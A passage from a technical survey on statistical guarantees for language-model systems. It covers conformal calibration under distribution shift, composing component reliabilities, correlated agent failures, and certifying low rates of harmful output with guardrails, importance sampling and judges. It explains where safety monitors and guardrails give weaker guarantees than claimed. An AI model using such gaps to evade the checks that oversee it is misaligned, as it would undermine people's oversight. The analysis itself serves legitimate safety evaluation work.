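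The bound also guarantees nothing about any one answer. A system that returned every possible reply for nine questions out of ten and an empty set for the tenth would satisfy it. A service that kept missing on interaction questions would also satisfy it if it missed rarely enough on other questions. After a sudden change, α_t falls only as misses occur, so the misses fall on the customers who ask first. With γ = 0.01, it takes ten misses in a row to bring α_t from 0.1 down to 0.01. With γ = 0.05, it takes only two, and the bound tightens to 19/T, but the size of the sets then varies much more from question to question.

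With free text, the method must be able to return a set that can't miss. If the model's 20 sampled answers are all wrong, returning all of them is still a miss, and α_t can keep falling without any effect. Adding an option such as "ask a pharmacist" and counting it as a success solves this. A later section covers online methods for agents' actions.

### Taking the largest threshold

A cloud provider may switch between a few known settings without telling the pharmacy which one is running. Doula and Mühlhäuser, whose measurements of lost coverage appeared in the previous section, also tested a simple repair. The operator calibrates separately for each setting c, which gives a threshold q_c, and always uses the largest:

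q_max = max over c of q_c.

Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so a set built with the highest threshold includes every answer that the correct threshold for the current setting would allow. Coverage is therefore at least 90% in every setting. The operator needs calibration scores from every setting but doesn't need to know which one is in use.

Mixing the calibration data from all the settings isn't enough. When Doula and Mühlhäuser mixed the data from their 12 settings and ran the models at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, coverage on MMLU-Pro exam questions averaged 69%. With the largest threshold, coverage ranged from 90% to 97%, depending on the model.

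The increase in set size varied widely. For Gemma-2-2B on the 14 classes of DBpedia-14, the average set grew from 3.5 labels to 6.0. For several models on MMLU-Pro, the average size barely changed because the setting in use already had one of the highest thresholds. Those models' sets would grow more in other settings. The rule does not protect against settings that nobody calibrated.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to make the sets smaller by inferring from the model's probabilities which settings are plausible and taking the largest threshold among those. This usually produced even larger sets, because the method has to reserve part of its permitted error for wrong inferences. For Qwen2.5-3B on the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA, the average set contained 4.96 options, compared with 1.47 for the simple rule.

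### A combined method from 2026

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas for models that choose from a fixed list of options and may abstain. A small statistical model estimates the risk that each choice is wrong. Learn Then Test sets a risk threshold for each known kind of input, with 90% confidence that at most a chosen share of the answers given are wrong. A router picks the threshold for each new input by comparing it with stored examples. If the input looks unfamiliar, or a monitor has detected a change in the stream of inputs, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one calibrated on familiar data and the other on two datasets that stand in for unfamiliar data.

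The guarantee holds only for kinds of input with their own calibration data. For other kinds, Saeed and colleagues counted how often the error rate exceeded the target. They tested two versions of the open model Qwen3 on nine kinds of changed input, such as new subjects, different class frequencies and reworded options, using three random seeds for a total of 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a 10% target.

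| Method | Tests over target, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Tests over target, 4-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability as the risk score, one threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, one threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Full method with routing | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Stricter threshold for every input | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

The learned risk score helped a lot on the smaller model, while routing made almost no difference. Using the stricter threshold for every input worked best, and this applies the largest-threshold idea to abstention. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, five of the full method's six failures came from a single seed, which suggests that one unlucky calibration caused most of them.

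The full method answered 33% of the changed inputs with the smaller model and 60% with the larger one. At a 5% target it answered only 0% and 1.4%, so the absence of failures at that target is not evidence that the method works. It also did badly when the models were confidently wrong. In simulated streams that switched to exam questions from MMLU, moving to the stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of streams over the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

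One of the monitors compares how often the model chooses each option with the usual frequencies, and needs no labels. It detected 95% to 99% of the streams in which the mix of classes had changed completely, while monitors based on the model's confidence or the wording of the inputs detected at most 1%. A pharmacy that chooses among standard replies could easily count them in the same way, then use weights or group thresholds once it knows which questions have become more common.

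| Repair | What the chain must know | A case where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate threshold for each group | The group of each question, and enough labels in every group | The bad answers fall in a group nobody defined |
| Fitted threshold of Cherian and colleagues | A list of groups or features, which may overlap | Weak confidence values, so that the filter deletes most of the text |
| Weighted conformal prediction | How much more or less common each kind of question has become | A leaflet gains a warning, or a new medicine appears |
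| Fixed weights of Barber and colleagues | Which examples are most like the new questions, and limits on how far the rest differ | Large or unknown distances, which make the bound useless |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Whether each set contained an acceptable answer, soon after returning it | A burst of misses after a sudden change |
| Largest threshold | Calibration scores from every setting that might be in use | A setting that is missing from the list |
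| Method of Saeed and colleagues | Labels for each known kind of input, and stand-ins for unfamiliar ones | New questions on which the model is confidently wrong |

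## Combining the guarantees of several components

The pharmacy's customers see only the service's final output, so the chain wants to know how often every part works on the same question. Suppose its retriever has a level of 98% and its answering model, after some improvement, a level of 95%. Multiplying the two gives 93.1%, which is nearly right however the two parts' failures are related. But for two filters that check the same answers, multiplying can give a result that is wrong by a factor of twenty.

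### When levels multiply

Delahaye and Caillaud prove a composition theorem for probabilistic contracts. If one component meets its contract at level β1 and another meets its own at level β2, together they keep both guarantees at level β1 × β2. The theorem requires that the components control different variables, that their random inputs are separate, and that neither component produces a random input of the other. It also assumes that the two sets of random inputs are independent.

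To prove this, we call a history of a component's random inputs *good* if the component meets its guarantee for all values of its free inputs. By the definition of a level, the first component's history is good with probability at least β1, and the second's with probability at least β2. Once connected, each component can set some of the other's free inputs, but this can't break the guarantee of a component whose history is good. Both guarantees therefore hold whenever both histories are good. Because the histories are independent, this happens with probability at least β1 × β2. The bound can't be improved in general, because for two components with no variables in common, the probability that both guarantees hold can be exactly β1 × β2.

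The pharmacy's service breaks two of the conditions. The customer's question is a random input to both the retriever and the model, and the leaflet is a random input in the model's contract but also the retriever's output. Delahaye and Caillaud's repair for the leaflet makes it a free input, so that the model's guarantee must hold for any leaflet, and adds a small component called a *wrapper*, which passes on either a leaflet drawn from the old distribution or the one the retriever found. The question is still a random input to both parts, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

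Using one language model for both jobs makes their failures more likely to coincide. Two copies fail independently on unrelated questions, but in a pipeline they work on the same question, so wording that confuses one will probably confuse the other. If the provider updates the model, both copies also change at once.

### Two rules that don't need independence

The simplest rule adds up the failures. If the retriever fails on 2% of questions and the model on 5%, they can spoil at most 7% between them, however the failures overlap. For two parts with success probabilities p1 and p2, this *sum bound* is

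P(both succeed) ≥ p1 + p2 − 1.

For more parts, it is one minus the sum of all the failure probabilities. The *chain rule* is exact, but needs a conditional probability:

P(both succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds given that the first did).

What the chain can claim for the whole service depends on how someone measured the model's 95%.

| What the model's 0.95 describes | Both parts succeed |
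| --- | --- |
| All questions, with a tester supplying the right leaflet by hand | Between 0.93 and 0.95 |
| All questions, counting a wrong leaflet as no breach (the breach-free rate) | Exactly 0.93 |
| Only questions for which the retriever found the right leaflet | Exactly 0.931 |

With hand-supplied leaflets, the result is 0.93 if the retriever and the model never fail on the same question, and 0.95 if the retriever fails only on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. With the breach-free rate, the model's failures all occur on questions with the right leaflet, so the result is exactly 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. If 0.98 and 0.95 are minimums rather than exact rates, the results in the last two rows are minimums too. These results cover only questions that meet the retriever's assumption.

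The combined guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. If each of twenty parts succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the sum bound guarantees that all of them succeed with probability at least 0.80. If each 0.99 is instead the probability that a part succeeds given that all earlier parts did, the chain rule gives 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.818. To guarantee 95% for twenty parts by the sum bound, each part may fail on at most one question in 400, and conformal calibration needs at least 399 labelled examples to set a finite threshold at that rate.

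### Filters that back each other up

Two filters that look for bad answers combine differently, because a bad answer reaches the customer only if both miss it. If each filter misses 5% of bad answers and the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.25%. If both filters miss the same answers, the pair still misses 5%. Positive correlation between the misses puts the figure between these two extremes. If 50 of every 1,000 answers are bad, a bad answer gets through on one question in 8,000 when the misses are independent and one in 400 when they are identical.

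Filters built in different ways can still miss the same bad answers, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bad answers contain a blatant error and 100 contain a subtle one. Each filter catches every blatant error and, independently of the other filter, half of the subtle ones. Each then misses 50 answers, or 5%, but about 25 get past both, ten times the 2.5 given by the product rule.

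The covariance c between the successes of two parts measures how far they tend to succeed and fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues use it to correct the product rule in both cases:

P(both succeed) = p1 × p2 + c, and P(both fail) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) + c.

When failures tend to coincide, c is positive and both products are too low, so the product rule understates the reliability of parts that must all succeed and overstates the reliability of filters that back each other up. For the retriever and the model, assuming independence overstates the chance that both succeed by at most 0.1 percentage points. For the filters, the same assumption can leave out nineteen in twenty of the bad answers that get through.

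Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this correlation in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (August 2026). Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts had assumed the agents were independent and multiplied their reliabilities, and the new experiment tested that assumption. One agent handed its work to another on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and a program scored both agents. The first agent was always Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters. Each second agent they tried ran on 6,000 tasks.

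| Second agent | Both succeed, by the product rule | Both succeed, measured | Both fail, by the product rule | Both fail, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small again | 38% | 60% | 15% | 36% |
| Ministral 8B, from the same company | 30% | 48% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B, from Google | 39% | 58% | 14% | 33% |

When both agents ran Mistral Small, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may come from the first agent passing on bad work, but failures were also strongly correlated when the agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation significantly. Whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference, but this comparison included only one model from the same company and one from another, so it is weak evidence for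 a general rule.

These models failed far more often than a pharmacy would accept, but the correlation persisted when failures were rare. With xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent, both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn operators not to multiply the reliabilities of parts that share a model, because the result overstates the system's reliability. That is right for backups, but in the handoff they measured, where both agents must succeed, multiplying understates reliability, giving 38% when the true figure is 60%.

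The pharmacy can avoid the problem by running both filters on the same bad answers and counting those that both miss. To show with 95% confidence that the pair misses at most 0.25%, it would need to test 1,197 bad answers and find none that both filters miss. Testing each filter separately takes far fewer examples, which is presumably why people are tempted to multiply the separate results.

### When a guarantee doesn't meet the next assumption

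Levels combine along a chain only if each part's guarantee covers what the next part assumes. Suppose the pharmacy adds a translator for customers who read Polish, and the translator's contract assumes that its input agrees with the leaflet. The answering model guarantees only that its set contains an acceptable answer, so a set with one good answer and two bad ones meets the guarantee. If the translator takes one of the bad answers, its assumption fails and its contract gives no guarantee about the translation.

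The chain could translate every draft and pass on the whole set. If the translator renders an acceptable draft correctly 99% of the time, at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of the translated sets contain an acceptable answer. Alternatively, the chain could add a selector whose contract assumes only that the set contains an acceptable draft and guarantees that the selector picks one. If the selector succeeds on 90% of such sets, customers get an acceptable answer 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. If it instead picked at random from three drafts, at most one of which was acceptable, that rate would fall to about 32%.

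Even when the wording of two contracts fits, extra material can make the second component's inputs differ from its calibration data. The retriever's contract guarantees the current leaflet for every medicine the customer named, and returning three irrelevant leaflets as well doesn't violate it. The assumption about leaflets in the model's contract still holds, but the model's coverage may drop if the calibration questions came with only the right leaflets.

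Filtering changes the inputs in a similar way. In the example with blatant and subtle errors, the second filter misses 5% of all bad answers but half of those that reach it, because the first filter has removed every blatant error. If a stage fails on a share α of all inputs and an earlier filter lets through a share s, the stage may fail on up to α/s of what it receives. With α at 5%, the failure rate can reach 10% if half the inputs get through, and 100% if one in twenty does.

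The stricter contracts of Hampus and Nyberg still hold after filtering, because a minimum that holds for every input also holds for any selection of those inputs. Conformal guarantees hold only on average, so developers must calibrate each stage on the inputs that earlier stages let through. They can run fresh labelled questions through the finished earlier stages and calibrate the next stage on those that pass. Reusing the questions that set an earlier threshold would break exchangeability, so each stage needs its own calibration questions, as in SCOPE-Gen.

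### A three-layer proposal for agents

Bensalem and colleagues apply the chain rule to the safety of agents. In their May 2026 proposal, an agent's plan has to pass three layers. Each layer has its own probabilistic contract, and each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver has told to visit three residents.

- The **user layer** checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the home's rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a visit during rest hours.
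- The **operational layer** uses sensor data to decide whether present conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The **functional layer** controls movement as it happens. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

The system is safe if all three guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for the probability that they all hold, each requiring more information than the last. They illustrate the formulas with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which they chose with published results in mind but did not measure on any robot.

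| Formula | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum bound | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | 0.770 |
| Sum bound plus the overlap of each pair of failures | 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 | 0.830 |
| Inclusion–exclusion, which also subtracts the runs where all three fail | 0.830 − 0.004 | 0.826 |
| Chain rule | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

Bensalem and colleagues present the table's second formula as a lower bound, but its result is above the exact figure of 0.826. Adding back the overlap of every pair gives one extra count to runs in which all three layers fail, so the formula is an upper bound. Adding back only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower bound of 0.81.

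The last two formulas are both exact, but their results differ because their inputs conflict. The chain rule uses a success rate of 0.94 for the operational layer on plans that the user layer got right, which implies that both layers fail on 4.3% of runs. The inclusion–exclusion calculation assumes 2%. If both calculations use 2%, the chain rule also gives 0.826.

The proposal's boldest claim is that three layers are necessary. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the facts needed for each check become available at different times. The robot must know whether a plan is authorised before it acts, but it can't know whether a room is closed until it looks, or whether it will hit someone until it is moving. A two-stage design must therefore either leave something uncertified or do three checks inside two components, and they count the second option as a three-layer design with a hidden boundary.

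Counting it that way makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any single component that did all three jobs would count as support for it. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that anyone who wants to audit the three checks separately needs explicit boundaries between them. The chain rule works for any number of events in any order, so there is no mathematical reason to choose three. The pharmacy's service doesn't move anything, so it doesn't need a functional layer. Even for the robot, the order isn't strict, because the system revises the plan when furniture blocks the way, and the user layer then has to check a plan that depends on what the robot has detected.

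Bensalem and colleagues also argue, against those who would train safety into the model, that training and contracts complement each other. They respond to other objections by limiting the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to leave time for three checks, and by acknowledging that a layer could meet its safety contract by blocking every action.

Bensalem and colleagues regard the four formulas as targets for certification until researchers solve the remaining estimation problems. They acknowledge that nobody can yet rigorously estimate the layers' probabilities from the dependent steps of an agent's run, and that combining estimates from several layers increases the uncertainty. Layers that share a language model may fail together, which makes the sum bound too pessimistic to certify some systems that are safe enough. Bensalem and colleagues would also like a guarantee to weaken gradually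 as conditions drift from its assumption, but this requires a way to measure how much two meanings differ. With several agents, one agent's messages can mislead another, and the three layers don't check those messages.

### Certifying a chain from partial tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the independence assumption with measurements of how often parts succeed together. Their method has four steps:

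1. Run the parts on the same tasks and record which of them pass.
2. Calculate how often each part passes and how often each pair passes together. If the data allow, do the same for each group of three.
3. Put a confidence interval around every rate, wide enough that all the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence.
4. Among all joint distributions whose rates lie within the intervals, find the lowest probability that every part passes. This is the *certified floor*.

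The last step is to solve a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Four components have 16 possible patterns of pass and fail, and the solution is the worst-case probability distribution over those patterns.

Knowing how often each pair of parts passes together can raise the lower bound on how often all parts pass. Suppose each of three parts passes 60% of tasks, and each pair passes 46.5% in common. The sum bound, which ignores the pairs, is zero. With the pairs, the tasks that part one passes but part two fails make up 13.5% of all tasks, and the same is true for part three. All three parts therefore pass at least 60% − 13.5% − 13.5% = 33% of tasks. Multiplying the three pass rates, as if the parts were independent, would give 21.6%.

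The main test used 717 tasks and four copies of one model. The pass rates for single copies and pairs gave a certified floor of 0.2455 for all four passing. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised the floor to 0.4116, and the measured rate was 0.5328. If each copy passed about 61% of tasks, as in a similar arrangement with three copies, the sum bound would again be zero and the product rule would give about 0.14, so measuring pairs and groups of three helped a lot. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this four-stage data, but the copies worked side by side on the same task. No test has yet shown how high the floor would be for four agents that hand work to each other.

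They also show why fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence is risky. They simulated a distribution with the same pass rates for single parts and pairs as the fitted model, but a lower chance that all parts pass. A lower limit meant to hold 95% of the time held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data made the limit more precise around the wrong value. The certified floor held in every trial.

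The certified floor is infeasible for a system with fifty parts, because the number of patterns doubles with each added part. It also applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and layout that produced the data.

### Testing the parts or testing the whole

If all the parts have run together on the same tasks, a simpler method is to count the tasks on which every part passed. In the four-copy data, every part passed on 382 of 717 tasks. This gives an ordinary 95% lower limit of about 0.50 for the true rate, well above the certified floor of 0.41. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the direct count whenever the complete system has run from end to end. Their floor is for cases where it hasn't, for example when suppliers have tested pairs of parts but nobody has assembled them all.

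Testing a pipeline end to end takes much less labelling than testing each part separately. To show with 95% confidence that a twenty-part pipeline succeeds at least 95% of the time, a company needs 59 random end-to-end runs without a failure. To show the same with separate tests and the sum bound, it must show that each part fails at most once in 400 runs. If the permitted 5% risk of error is split equally across the twenty tests, each part needs 2,394 runs without a failure. An end-to-end test also accounts for correlated failures, filtered inputs and badly matched contracts without anyone having to identify them.

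Separate contracts are still useful because a buyer needs them to choose parts before the system is built and to find out which part is at fault afterwards. But when one part changes, the contracts for the others may need to be checked again. If the chain replaces its retriever, the model receives different leaflets, so its old 95% guarantee may no longer hold even though the model is the same.

The pharmacy chain can measure both the whole service and its parts with one set of runs. It sends 1,000 fresh questions through the finished service, and its pharmacists mark each final result and note whether the leaflet was right. Suppose the leaflet was right for 980 questions and the model answered 931 of those acceptably. The end-to-end figure is then 93.1%, with levels of 98% for the retriever and 95% for the model. If a later sample gives 880 good results, the chain can tell from the same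 records whether the retriever is finding the right leaflet less often or the model is doing worse with the leaflets it gets.

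## Bounding how often a model produces harmful output

If the pharmacy's service omits a warning from one answer in ten, a pharmacist or an alert customer may still notice. An answer that tells someone to take ten times the safe dose is much more serious, so the chain would want a far lower limit on how often such answers occur. Companies that run general chatbots want similar limits for abuse, leaks of private data and help with crimes. We assume that prompts come from one fixed distribution and that the model gives each a single response. The next section covers hostile users and agents that act over many steps.

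Harmful answers are rarer than ordinary errors, so a sample of 999 answers may well contain none. A single harmful answer can do lasting damage, which an average doesn't reflect. People can't read enough answers to catch rare events, so a program usually has to label the answers, and it makes mistakes.

### How many clean samples a low rate requires

Suppose a share p of responses is harmful. If the chain draws n independent prompts and samples one response to each, the probability that none is harmful is (1 − p)^n. When it finds no harm, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. The upper limit on p therefore solves

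(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. With 3,000 clean samples, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

| Rate to certify with 95% confidence | Samples needed if none is harmful | Samples needed if one is harmful | Harmful responses a day at that rate, from 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 1,000 |
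| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.75 million | 100 |

A pharmacist who read one answer a minute would need 50 hours to read 3,000 answers and about 25 working years to read 3 million. Conformal risk control needs fewer examples because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but it still needs at least 99,999 examples to limit the rate of harmful output to 1 in 100,000, even if none of them is harmful.

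A model's true rate of harmful responses also has to be far below the certified rate for the model to pass reliably. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a sample of 3,000 responses contains at least one harmful response 63% of the time. For a 90% chance that the sample contains none, the true rate must be below about 1 in 28,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a small error in treating a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, as certain to produce a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is the same 63%, so 37% of days would have none.

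The samples must come from separate prompts. Sampling 3,000 responses to one prompt would give an estimate of the rate of harmful output for that prompt, but almost no information about the others.

### Choosing between a helpful reply and a safer one

Conformal Arbitrage passes close decisions from a primary model to a more careful guardian. Overman and Bayati tested it on the conflict between helpfulness and safety, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Its labels record which reply is more helpful, which is safer, and how severe each reply's safety violation is, from 0 to 3. They kept the 3,552 prompts where the replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply was not the safer one.

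GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness and was told to ignore safety. The guardian, which stood in for a human safety expert, was a simple rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. Overman and Bayati calibrated on 500 prompts and tested on another 500, and repeated this 30 times. In the table, excess severity is the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the less severe one.

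| System | Chose the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Decisions passed to the guardian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| α = 0.3 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

At α = 0.3, the system chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often than a random mix of the two models with the same average severity. The guardian's 15.6% should be zero given how Overman and Bayati selected the prompts, so the dataset's "safer" and severity labels presumably disagree on about one prompt in six.

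The guarantee is weaker than it appears in the table. The guardian's score is defined as 1 for the less severe reply and 0 for the other, so α limits how often the system drops the less severe reply. Average excess severity could be up to three times that frequency. It stayed below α in every test, but the theorem doesn't ensure this. The loss is also relative, so choosing a reply of severity 2 counts as zero loss if the alternative has severity 3. With 500 examples, the target can't be below 0.2%, which is 200 times the 1-in-100,000 rate in the earlier table.

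### Checking each claim during writing

The pharmacy's model writes its own text instead of choosing between two finished replies. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system for free text that uses a guardrail model, which is a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content. Each time the language model finishes a claim, roughly a sentence, the guardrail scores the response so far. If the score is too poor, the system deletes the claim and has the model write another. If new attempts keep scoring poorly, the system disturbs the model's stored internal state to make them more varied.

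To certify the system, Kang and colleagues run it on calibration prompts and average the guardrail's probability that each finished response is unsafe. They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to compute an upper limit on the long-run average, as in Learn Then Test. They tested the system with Llama 3.1 models on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. The measured average stayed below the target of 0.10 in every configuration. A response took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the system stored the guardrail's earlier calculations. Generating ten responses and picking the safest took over 40 seconds and gave a higher average risk.

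Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the risk of each response, but the inequalities in the proof apply only to averages.

According to another theorem in the paper, the system without the disturbance step produces acceptable responses in the same proportions as the original model. This isn't true in general. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and the guardrail accepts every continuation of A but only a tenth of the continuations of B. Among the original model's acceptable responses, 91% open with A. A system that rewrites only the rejected claim keeps B as the opening, so only 50% of its responses open with A. The certificate uses measurements of finished responses, so it doesn't depend on this theorem.

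### How many tries until the first unsafe response

Average risk can hide large differences between prompts. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how many responses a model must generate for a given prompt to produce an unsafe one. If the responses are independent and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, this takes 1,000 responses on average, but there is a 10% chance that an unsafe one appears within the first 105 or so.

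For a very safe prompt, measuring the wait for a harmful response could take millions of tries. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such records *censored*, and *survival analysis* is the set of methods for using them correctly. A prompt that has produced 500 safe responses is like a patient who is alive after 500 days. Leaving it out, or recording its wait as exactly 500, would make prompts look more dangerous than they are.

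The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, a number of responses that the wait will probably exceed.
2. For each calibration prompt, decide at random whether to test it. If so, sample responses until one is unsafe or their number reaches the prediction.
3. Estimate how often the unsafe response came too early. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four prompts.
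4. Choose the highest set of predictions for which this estimate is at most α.

Prompts that are predicted to go longer before producing a harmful output take more testing, so they get a lower chance of selection. Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities to make the estimate as stable as possible within a fixed budget.

With α = 0.1, the resulting bounds should hold for about 90% of new prompts. A bound of 200 means the first 199 responses should be safe. The theorem's guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ over the data, after subtracting a margin for sampling error. For the roughly 19,900 calibration prompts in the main experiment, that margin is at least three percentage points at 95% confidence. The proof requires prompts to be independent but allows responses to the same prompt to depend on each other.

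For that experiment, Davidov and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic language. They generated about 30 million responses, about 25 million of them to train the predictor, and labelled them with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Before calibration, the predicted bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler scheme that set sampling limits without regard to the prompt gave invalid bounds with small budgets. The optimised scheme kept coverage close to 90% with every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew.

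A service could apply stronger checks to prompts with low bounds, and computing each bound takes only one run of the predictor. However, the 90% is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for having especially high or low bounds, so the guarantee doesn't justify exempting the prompts with the highest bounds from checks.

### Sampling harmful responses more often

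Angell and colleagues first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one response per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without wording designed to defeat safety training. For each request, they took one response at temperature 0 and then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
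| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge produced these labels, and its errors may account for some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one response labeled harmful.

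To measure low rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. Each harmful response counts in proportion to

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

Suppose half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

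The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a pharmacy that rents its model from a cloud provider couldn't use it without the provider's help.

Because their estimates required less computation, Angell and colleagues could also measure the effect of wording. They had xAI's Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. A low rate for one wording therefore doesn't show that the topic is safe.

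They then used the rates from some prompts to predict the worst rate among others. If a share s of prompts has a rate above some level, the chance that n independent prompts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each response has a probability s = 0.1% of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output in n = 1,000 responses is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the 7,725 rephrasings were split at random, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request that had already been measured.

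These estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far too low. If the altered model rarely produces a type of harm that the original model produces, a sample of 1,000 may contain none of it. One published estimate is exactly zero, which can't be the true rate for a model that gives every possible text some probability.

### A lower limit that is certain

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower limit on the harm rate for one prompt, with no sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the harm rate is the total probability of the harmful ones. If a search finds several different harmful responses, the harm rate is at least the sum of their probabilities. For example, if two harmful responses have probabilities of 3 and 1 in 10 million, the rate is at least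 4 in 10 million.

The program searches the branches of possible text that seem most likely to lead to harm. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, every continuation of it also counts as harmful, so the program adds the probability of the whole branch to its lower limit on the probability of harmful output. This limit can only rise as the search continues. If the judge's labels are right, a poor search still gives a valid limit, though a low one.

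For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a search with a budget of 1,000 word fragments showed that the rate of harmful responses was at least 4 in 10 million. With the same budget, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which showed only that the rate was at most 5.2%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 in 3/n with about 3.7. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

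The search can disprove a supplier's claim that a model never gives a harmful response to a certain prompt. But because it only finds a minimum rate of harmful responses, and the true rate could be much higher, it can't show that the model is safe. Certifying the model requires an upper limit on that rate, which still takes thousands or millions of samples with no harmful responses.

### When the judge makes mistakes

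All of these results are about what a judge labels harmful. Suppose the judge flags a share f of responses and misses a share m of the truly harmful ones. Since it flags at least 1 − m of the harmful responses,

true harm rate ≤ f / (1 − m).

If the chain certifies that f is at most 1 in 100,000 and m is at most 20%, the true rate of harmful responses is at most 1.25 in 100,000. If the judge misses 90% of harmful responses, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. Without a limit on m, the certificate gives no useful limit on the true rate. When each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

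False alarms can make a strict target unreachable, although they don't invalidate the formula. If the judge flags one harmless response in 1,000, f can't fall to 1 in 100,000. People can solve this by reviewing the flagged responses, about 300 in a sample of 300,000, and counting only those they confirm are harmful.

The miss rate must also be measured on the responses that customers receive. For example, a model might draft 1,000 harmful responses per million. If a guardrail like the one in C-SafeGen catches 900 and the system replaces them with harmless ones, customers receive the other 100. If the same guardrail then certifies the output, it flags none of those 100, so f is zero even though 1 response in 10,000 is harmful. Its miss rate is 10% on the drafts but 100% on the responses sent. The final labels should therefore come from people or from a judge that makes different mistakes from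 the guardrail.

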